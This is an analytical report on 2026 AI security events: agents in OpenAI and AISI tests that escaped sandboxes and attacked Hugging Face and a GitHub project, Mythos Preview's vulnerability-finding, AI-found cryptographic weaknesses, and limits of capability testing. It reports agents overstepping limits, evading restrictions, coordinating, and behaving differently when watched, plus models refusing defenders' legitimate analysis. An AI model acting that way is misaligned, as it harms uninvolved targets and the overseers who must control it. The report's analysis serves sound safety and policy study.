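In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 went on to attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Every replay began inside a run that had already gone wrong, so the 83% does not estimate how often the model would attack in general. The gap between the models is more informative, and suggests that training can make this behaviour much rarer. AISI's October report, *Investigating alignment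 failures in AISI's incident*, found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. So some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes that nobody is testing it.

### Who had warning, and who bore the risk

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Agents began acting on outside systems | 8 July | 25 July |
| The organisation running the test noticed | 19 July | 28 July |
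| The public learned who was responsible | 21 July | August |
| Known harm | Stolen data and credentials, and a costly rebuild | None found |

The targets had no warning in either case, but OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face, and had found them controlling one of its own services six days before the break-in. Warning Hugging Face on 5 July might have achieved little, because nobody knew whom the agents would attack or which flaws they would use. Stopping the evaluation would have protected every possible target, and AISI stopped its own in about an hour. When the danger comes from a test, the organisation running it can respond much faster than anyone else.

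Hugging Face also lost time because its defenders had worse access to AI than the attacker did. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the defenders first asked Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work. Their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself, and did in hours what it says would usually take days.

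OpenAI and AISI chose the safeguards and would have learned something useful from the results, but much of the risk fell on Hugging Face, its customers and the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part in a test. Testing by outside organizations can itself cause spillovers, even when the tester is a public body like AISI, whose job is to catch dangers before they reach the public.

Schneier on Security asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compared the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, however, while nobody at OpenAI told the agents to leave their sandboxes. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California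 sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

OpenAI's statements as of August could support either side of the argument over whether the attack was foreseeable. In its technical report, the company attributed the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which suggests that nobody could have been expected to foresee it. But the company also conceded that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

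### Why the damage stopped there

Either attack could have started at a system that many others depend on. Many developers download models and software from Hugging Face, so malicious code hidden in those downloads could have reached thousands of organisations. An open-source project can spread harm in the same way, just as the Ukrainian tax program spread NotPetya.

The agents' aims seem to have limited the damage at Hugging Face more than its defences did. They wanted information about a test, so they copied files and had no reason to break anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The attack had also begun to fade before Hugging Face contained it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of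 all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers don't know why. An attacker trying to cause a cascade would have had the same access and no reason to stop.

In the British case, people stopped the attack. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

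### What would carry over to ordinary use

The test conditions explain much of this behaviour. In both cases the organisers had asked for hacking and removed the safeguards against it, and some of the tasks were impossible or appeared to be. OpenAI also let its agents work on a task for far longer than customers can. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses with its public models, attempts to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

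The effect is large, but it comes from the company's own preliminary experiments. It is less reassuring for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. If participation had fallen exactly a hundredfold, seven agents would still have joined the attack, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

Anthropic has evidence that such incidents are rare outside faulty tests. It searched its records for evaluations in which Claude had reached the internet, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts. The search found four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew about. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but it had a live internet connection by mistake.

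Some of the incidents occurred outside hacking tests. In May, OpenAI's agents first tried to get around their restrictions or contact one another while filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a missing protein database. Nobody had asked them to attack anything. The tasks were accidentally impossible, as ordinary work sometimes is, and training had at times rewarded agents for completing tasks by forbidden means. AISI's faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened in its test either, since Mythos 5 went beyond its task in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the problem properly.

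Monitoring heavily affects how much of this would happen in a company's everyday use of AI. Before July, OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this evaluation. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Ordinary coding work was therefore probably safer than the test, and the greater danger was in research that the company assumed its sandboxes would contain.

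## What happened when Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview?

The organisations that AI agents attacked in July had no warning. Three months earlier, Anthropic had tried to warn people about a different danger. It had a private model that could break into widely used software, and it gave selected defenders access before attackers had anything as good. The dates are clear enough that we can measure how much time this gave defenders and see what people did with it.

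### From first use to announcement

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after the company's 24-hour safety review. Nobody had trained the model specifically to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. The paper describes about a month of testing before the announcement, so Anthropic probably learned how dangerous the model was some time after staff started using it.

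The public first heard of the model by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. The software behind the company's blog made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. One file was a draft announcement in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already testing it.

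The leak came 12 days before the official announcement, but it gave defenders little to act on. They knew that a powerful hacking model existed, but they didn't know which programs it had found flaws in, and most couldn't try it on their own systems.

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme to use the model defensively. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws. Many had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Fixing flaws in the partners' software would also protect the many people who depend on it.

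### What the model could do

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Carlini and colleagues found it in a search that took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000 in total.

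Another flaw had remained for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. This flaw was less serious, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

Mythos Preview was also much better at building attacks than Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

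These results came from the company selling the model. In its spring financial stability report, Spain's central bank cautioned that nobody had yet fully and independently confirmed the model's abilities, and that the announcement might partly be marketing (Banco de España, *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security*, 2026).

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an independent test by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best, completed an average of 16 steps.

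Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. The tests support Anthropic's claim of a large improvement, but they don't show that a major bank was at risk, because neither simulated network had active defenders.

### How much warning each group had

On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) named the chief executives of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and three other banks among those summoned. JPMorgan's chief executive couldn't attend, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner. The regulators were worried about the whole financial system because banks share so much software. The IMF later described how this weakness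 could lead to a financial crisis.

Canada's central bank, its six largest banks and other financial bodies met on 10 April to discuss cyber risk from Anthropic's AI. OSFI, the country's bank regulator, said at the time that it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). On 29 April, OSFI emailed a warning to company executives, GDN Online reported. In the bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OSFI named Mythos Preview and said that frontier AI greatly reduces the time available to respond to risks.

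British authorities were in urgent talks with the national cybersecurity agency by 12 April, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Ten days later a group of regulators and financial firms met to discuss the new models, and its chairs declared the industry "prepared", James (2026) reported for Reuters. On 15 May the authorities published a joint statement telling firms to consider automated defences that could keep up with AI-driven attacks (FCA, 2026). Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) noted that the statement introduced no new requirements.

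Banks in the euro area had the least access to Mythos. Some European regulators and executives complained that they had been left in the dark because most couldn't test the model, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Several of the largest American banks were already testing it. When The Next Web published *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, the Canadian government had access, but the euro area's banks still appeared to lack it.

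The warning ended, at least in part, when the public could use a comparable model. By 30 April, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as capable as Mythos Preview. Willison (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

| Group | First notice | Access to Mythos Preview | Days until 30 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February | Yes | 65 |
| Early-access customers | 26 March or earlier | Yes | At least 35 |
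| General public | 26 March, from the leak | No | 35 |
| Heads of large US banks | 7 April, from officials | Several banks | 23 |
| Large Canadian banks | 10 April, from officials | Unclear | 20 |
| British financial firms | 22 April, at the group's meeting | Few, if any | 8 |

The last three rows give the dates of official meetings, but any bank could read the announcement on 7 April. Anthropic had been talking to American officials before the announcement, so they knew earlier than American banks did.

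Software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. A maker told of a flaw on 7 April would therefore have had until 6 July, 67 days after the public gained access to GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, so not every criminal could act freely for those 67 days. Kimi K3, an open-weight model without such protection, came out in July. It could occasionally finish the same simulation but was weaker overall. Defenders who heard the news on 7 April therefore had more than three months before anyone could download a model of similar ability.

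#### The people who got in on the first day

A small unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group, which met in a private Discord channel, guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and appears to have helped the group get in through the contractor's systems.

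Bloomberg revealed this on 21 April, after the group gave its reporters a live demonstration. Anthropic replied that it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it had not noticed the intruders in two weeks. Anthropic had found no sign that they got beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly still had access when Fortune (2026) covered the story on 23 April, but had not used the model for attacks.

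If the intruders had been criminals, most defenders would have had no warning. Anthropic had vetted about 50 organisations but had not properly secured access through a contractor, so for at least two weeks the defenders' head start depended partly on the intruders' good intentions.

### Whether defenders used the head start

By 22 May, the partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of fixes.

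Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to the projects' maintainers and knew of fixes for 97, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The latest count, from Anthropic (2026), runs to 2 November and covers all its Claude models.

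| Stage | What it means | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Crashes and suspected flaws, before anyone checks them | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that outside security firms have examined | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported | Findings that maintainers have received | 5,087 |
| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | 629 |

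Anthropic found 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which are still unchecked, and maintainers have fixed 629. The flaws reported to maintainers are not all confirmed either. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. The other 1,862 came through the security firms, which leaves up to 4,147 confirmed findings that maintainers may not have heard about.

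Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that "confirmed" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

#### How the backlog grows

The number of reported flaws without a known fix grows whenever reports arrive faster than fixes:

backlog after t weeks = starting backlog + (reports per week − fixes per week) × t

On 22 May the backlog was 1,499 (1,596 reports minus 97 fixes). By 2 November, just over 23 weeks later, it was 4,458 (5,087 minus 629). Anthropic sent an average of 149 reports a week and maintainers released an average of 23 fixes a week, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. If maintainers had worked twice as fast, it would still have grown by more than 100 a week. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed nearly four years to clear the backlog.

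These figures are rough. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, some reports are mistaken, and some flaws are too minor to bother with. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its November totals, which lowered the number of reports below October's.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes: many reports were recent, it had probably missed some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. By November, the original 1,596 reports were all more than five months old, so the first reason no longer applied to them. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. The evidence for overload is stronger, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

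By contrast, companies using Anthropic's security tool with a public model, Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. They didn't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report, and they could assign their own paid staff to the work.

Slower reporting would help maintainers cope, but the flaws would stay in the software for someone else to find. A researcher at the security vendor VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Other people had evidently found the same flaws, and attackers could too.

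### Whether the alarm was justified

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks Anthropic's announcement was mostly good publicity. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, published in May, Schneier (2026) cited AISI's result for GPT-5.5 and an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model, which he said was just as good if the user gave it more help. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details.

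Cheap models can find flaws with expert help, which weakens the argument for secrecy. But Anthropic's main concern, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. A model that only finds flaws still leaves much of the skilled work to the attacker.

But GPT-5.5 had much of the same ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the 32-step attack. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which regained the lead. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulation no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

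So Schneier was right that Anthropic had no lasting monopoly on these skills. Mythos Preview had a clear lead on AISI's published tests when Anthropic announced it, but the public could use a similar model within 23 days. That short gap makes Anthropic's lead less impressive, but it also means the alarm came rather late. AISI had estimated in February that hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder reported that both models substantially exceeded that trend. In June, Anthropic (2026) released a successor in two configurations, Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5.

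Some evidence also supports Schneier's complaint about the data. About five months into the project, Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed public record showed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that Claude tended to overrate the severity of flaws. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical, and they agreed with the rating for about 62%. If the same share holds for all 6,202 findings with those ratings, nearly 3,900 are serious. Anthropic exaggerated the danger of many individual flaws, but the evidence supports its claim to have found thousands of serious ones.

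The evidence on actual attacks is more difficult for Anthropic. In an interview with Bressers, host of an open-source security podcast, Garrity said that the number of published software flaws had risen by about 45% in the first half of 2026, but the number known to be exploited by attackers had risen by only 5–10%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws therefore fell by roughly a quarter. Garrity suggested that attackers already had more flaws than they could use and kept returning to familiar targets. He saw a bigger immediate risk in the many new AI products that companies were installing without properly securing them.

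This is good evidence that no immediate wave of attacks followed the announcement, but weaker evidence about what would happen later. Garrity also found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation had fallen from 120 days to 80, although better detection may explain some of the change. At that pace, half of the exploited flaws published in May would not be known to be exploited until late July or August, after the data ended. GPT-5.5 had also been public for only about two months by then, and open-weight models of similar skill were not yet available.

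The warning could be partly responsible for a lack of attacks. Partners fixed thousands of flaws and regulators told banks to prepare, so nobody knows how many attacks there would have been otherwise. But a quiet period doesn't show that the warning worked, because a false alarm would also have been followed by few attacks. Figures for the second half of 2026 should be more informative, since they will cover months in which attackers had capable open-weight models.

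## What happened when private AI models found weaknesses in cryptography?

Mythos Preview found mistakes in particular programs, which maintainers could fix by changing the code. In 2026 private models also found weaknesses in the mathematics that programs of every kind use to keep data secret and check identities. These weaknesses can't be patched, so everyone who relies on a broken method has to replace it.

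### Why one discovery can reach so many systems

Public-key cryptography lets two computers set up a secret code even if they have never been in contact and someone is listening. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and the private key comes from the primes themselves, as TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* explains. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding the two primes from 3,233 alone takes some searching. For a typical RSA key, whose product has 617 digits, no publicly known method can find the primes in a useful time on today's computers.

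Public-key cryptography also provides digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a file, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it. Browsers use signatures to confirm that a bank's website is genuine, and computers use them to confirm that an update came from the software's maker. An attacker who could work out private keys could therefore read secret messages and forge updates or payments. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* points out that such an attacker could also forge digital passports.

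Public-key encryption depends on the unproven belief that certain problems are hard, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. AI models refuted one famous belief of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October. Most public-key systems in use rely on just two such problems, the factoring problem behind RSA and a related one involving elliptic curves. As a result, thousands of companies that write their own software and share no code can still be vulnerable to the same failure.

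Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, therefore published replacements, called post-quantum standards. ML-KEM sets up secret keys and ML-DSA produces signatures.

### The lattice results

The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards both rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices containing results from an unreleased Claude model. The main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind the two standards. This method is faster than any earlier one for extremely large keys, but much slower for the keys people use.

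Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that the old method takes 2ⁿ steps to break a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²).

| Key size (n) | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ steps | 2⁴⁴¹ steps |
| 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps | 2⁹⁹³ steps |
| 10,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps | 2¹⁷⁶⁶ steps |

The new method wins easily in the bottom row, but that is no help to someone attacking a key of size 100.

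Researchers who reviewed the real attack told NPR that it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the old ones.

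The results still matter for the long term. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reported that the panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon. Anthropic now has less confidence in "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes the two standards efficient. The other three papers made it more confident in lattices without that structure.

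Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, an experimental signature method not yet in use. HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

### The unpublished weaknesses

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced potentially more serious findings from tests of unreleased models. Each company had separately discovered weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet now. The companies said that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, explain their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

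Some clues suggest that elliptic curves are involved. LB.ua's *Криптовалюти дешевшають після попереджень АНБ США про ризики шифрування* (2026) reported that the NSA listed elliptic-curve algorithms among those that need replacing. But they already needed replacing because of quantum computers, so this proves little. The timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* is more suggestive. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December, a day after the NSA's warning, that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve.

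It is also unclear how close anyone is to a working attack. Axios reported on 6 December that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026). There may be no immediate threat if an attack needs far more computing power than attackers can afford, but the risk would grow as chips got cheaper and models improved the method.

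### Who heard first

| Date | Lattice results | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Anthropic gives the US government a draft | OpenAI and Anthropic tell the US government |
| 16 November | Anthropic shows the results to several cryptographers | |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the papers | |
| 2 December | | The NSA tells the public that weaknesses exist |
| 5 December | | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they found them |

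Some others heard about the unpublished weaknesses before the companies' announcement. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. In a post quoted by Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had also received a briefing. He called the matter "a big deal" but couldn't give details.

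On 2 December, the NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the agency's instructions, which include finding every use of a vulnerable algorithm in a system and planning to replace hardware that can't be updated. The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use.

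These messages seemed to conflict, but Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam explained in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that they concern different questions. Few attackers, if any, can break the encryption today, but some are already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt once they can, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A message sent this year could therefore become readable in ten years.

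NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the post-quantum standards on 3 December and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms, but it gave no new dates.

### How late is the migration?

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is moving to new cryptography fast enough. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old method. The organisation is in trouble if

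x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep each patient's record secret for 10 years and needs 5 years to migrate to new encryption, while the old encryption will hold for another 12. The last record sent with the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15, but attackers can read it from year 12. The migration is therefore three years late (10 + 5 − 12 = 3). Records sent in the first two years are safe because their ten years end by year 12, but if someone copies records sent in the next three years, attackers can read them before their ten years are up.

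Now suppose an AI company privately finds a shortcut, and attackers will find or steal it early enough to break the encryption in year 8 instead of year 12. If the company stays silent, the hospital will still calculate that it is three years late, when it is seven years late. Even an instant migration could not protect a record the hospital sent a year ago, which must stay secret until year 9, because an attacker may already have a copy.

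If the hospital heard about the shortcut today and migrated in two years, it would be four years late. If it heard a year from now and began only then, it would be five years late. The company could prevent the extra year's delay without publishing the shortcut, by persuading the hospital that z is smaller than people thought, although without details the hospital can't tell how much smaller.

For signatures, x is usually zero, because an attacker gains nothing by forging an update that computers no longer accept. The test then becomes y > z, which compares response time with warning time if people learn of the danger today.

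The time organisations take to move to post-quantum cryptography varies widely. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to migrate over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. According to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Cloudflare found that post-quantum encryption already protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to deal with most of the rest. Britain also wants large organisations to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

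A browser maker can update hundreds of millions of users within weeks, but a factory may have to replace machines whose built-in security checks nobody can change. Popular websites could therefore be safe years before the equipment that runs water and power systems.

### Why Bitcoin fell

The warning drove down cryptocurrency prices almost at once, although no one was known to have stolen coins through the new weaknesses. Bitcoin's owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so an attacker who could work out their private keys could spend their coins. On 3 December Bitcoin's price fell by as much as 15%, to its lowest level in more than two years. By 4 p.m. in New York it was $52,452, down 12% from the day before, and all digital tokens together had lost about $170 billion in market value in 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Threatening to Swallow the Crypto Trade*.

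The timing and the behaviour of other markets suggest that the warning was the main trigger. Shares in Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD rose that day, and European stocks ended little changed, so a general sell-off of risky investments can't explain most of the fall.

Other pressures probably made Bitcoin's fall worse. Before the warning, traders had already been leaving Bitcoin for AI stocks, and the price was more than 50% below its October 2025 peak. Analysts in The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) also pointed to investors' fragile appetite for risk and expectations of higher interest rates.

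Forced selling then added to the fall. A trader who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of Bitcoin loses the whole $10 if the price drops by 10%, so the exchange automatically sells the coins, which pushes the price down further. IBTimes UK reported in *Bitcoin Price Crashes 12% To Two-Year Low* that exchanges closed more than $2 billion of such positions in 24 hours, mostly bets that prices would rise. Nobody has separated the effect of the warning from that of these sales.

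The head of cryptocurrency at the trading platform eToro told the BBC that the market had overreacted to a warning about a danger that wasn't immediate, according to HuffPost Greece's *Χαμηλό δύο ετών για το Bitcoin*. That may be right, but a coin's price depends partly on whether people expect it to be safe in ten years. Investors couldn't judge how serious the danger was without knowing which algorithms were weak.

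### Whether to withhold the methods

The main argument for withholding the findings is that replacing a cryptographic method can take years, far longer than the 90 days software makers usually get to fix a flaw. If the companies published now, attackers could start work immediately, while many hospitals and factories would remain vulnerable into the 2030s. Secrecy also harms defenders less than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because the remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards, whichever old algorithm is weak.

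Without the details, though, a bank with thousands of systems to convert doesn't know which to convert first. Outsiders also can't check the claim that there is no immediate threat, and some distrust the NSA in particular. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that it had pushed a flawed random number generator, which Schneier described as a back door, into a NIST standard. The agency had also kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years. Here, though, it is telling people to abandon vulnerable algorithms, which would make its own spying harder.

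Critics also blame secrecy for the alarm that spread before the lattice papers came out. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders to reassure people, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more blame on commentators who speculated instead of waiting for the facts.

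Kobeissi's complaint is persuasive about the lattice results. Anthropic could have said earlier, without revealing the method, that these results threatened no system in use. But some critics concluded from the harmless papers that the companies had found nothing dangerous, and the NSA's warning proved them wrong two days later.

Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants AI companies to let academic cryptographers use their strongest models and to publish the attacks that failed. This would help people decide which methods to trust and would help attackers much less than publishing a successful attack would.

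The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to small teams in close contact with the agency. Axios added that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. It is not publicly known whether the companies complied. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), inferred that the companies were still running tests from a line in the joint statement, but that line only summarised someone else's opinion.

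Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, favours careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The joint statement gives her argument some support, since two rival companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, another member of the review group, made the related point to NPR that people can trust cryptography only if it has survived attempts to break it with the best available tools.

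A pause could still delay adversaries somewhat if they would otherwise steal the companies' work. But open-weight models have recently trailed the best private ones by roughly three to eight months. If they catch up as quickly in cryptography, a pause might protect OpenAI and Anthropic until they finish their migration in mid-2027, but not the federal agencies that have until 2030 or later to finish theirs. The delay could be longer if the discoveries took far more computing power than most adversaries have, but the companies have not disclosed how much they used.

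## Why is a dangerous capability hard to detect early?

Warning time starts only when somebody recognises a capability. The developer's own testers usually have the first chance to spot it, but they can easily miss it. Anthropic probably didn't know how well Mythos Preview could hack, even after its 24-hour review of the model.

### What a test can miss

A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given the model too few attempts, poor instructions or the wrong tools.

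A test can miss a dangerous ability simply because it includes too few attempts. Kimi K3 completed the British AI Security Institute's 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, three attempts will all fail 73% of the time (0.9³), and ten will all fail 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Attackers can make many more attempts. A thousand runs, as in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, can cost less than $20,000. A criminal gang could afford that, but a company with hundreds of abilities to check would hesitate to spend as much on each one.

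A model's abilities also depend on its instructions and tools. The small, cheap model that Schneier praised needed extra help from its user to match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, so a company that tested it without that help might conclude that it lacked the ability. Outsiders can also build better software around a model after its release, so a test that found no dangerous capability can go out of date even if the model never changes.

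Some abilities appear only when a model combines many steps. Suppose an attack works only if all 32 of its steps succeed, and the model succeeds at each with the same probability p. Its chance of completing the attack is p³².

| Success on each step | Success on all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |

A company that tested each step separately would see the success rate rise from 90% to 99%, which looks like modest progress, even though the model had gone from rarely completing the whole attack to usually completing it. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can notice a mistake and try again. But short tests tend to hide changes like the one from Opus 4.6, which never finished the British institute's attack, to Mythos Preview, which sometimes did.

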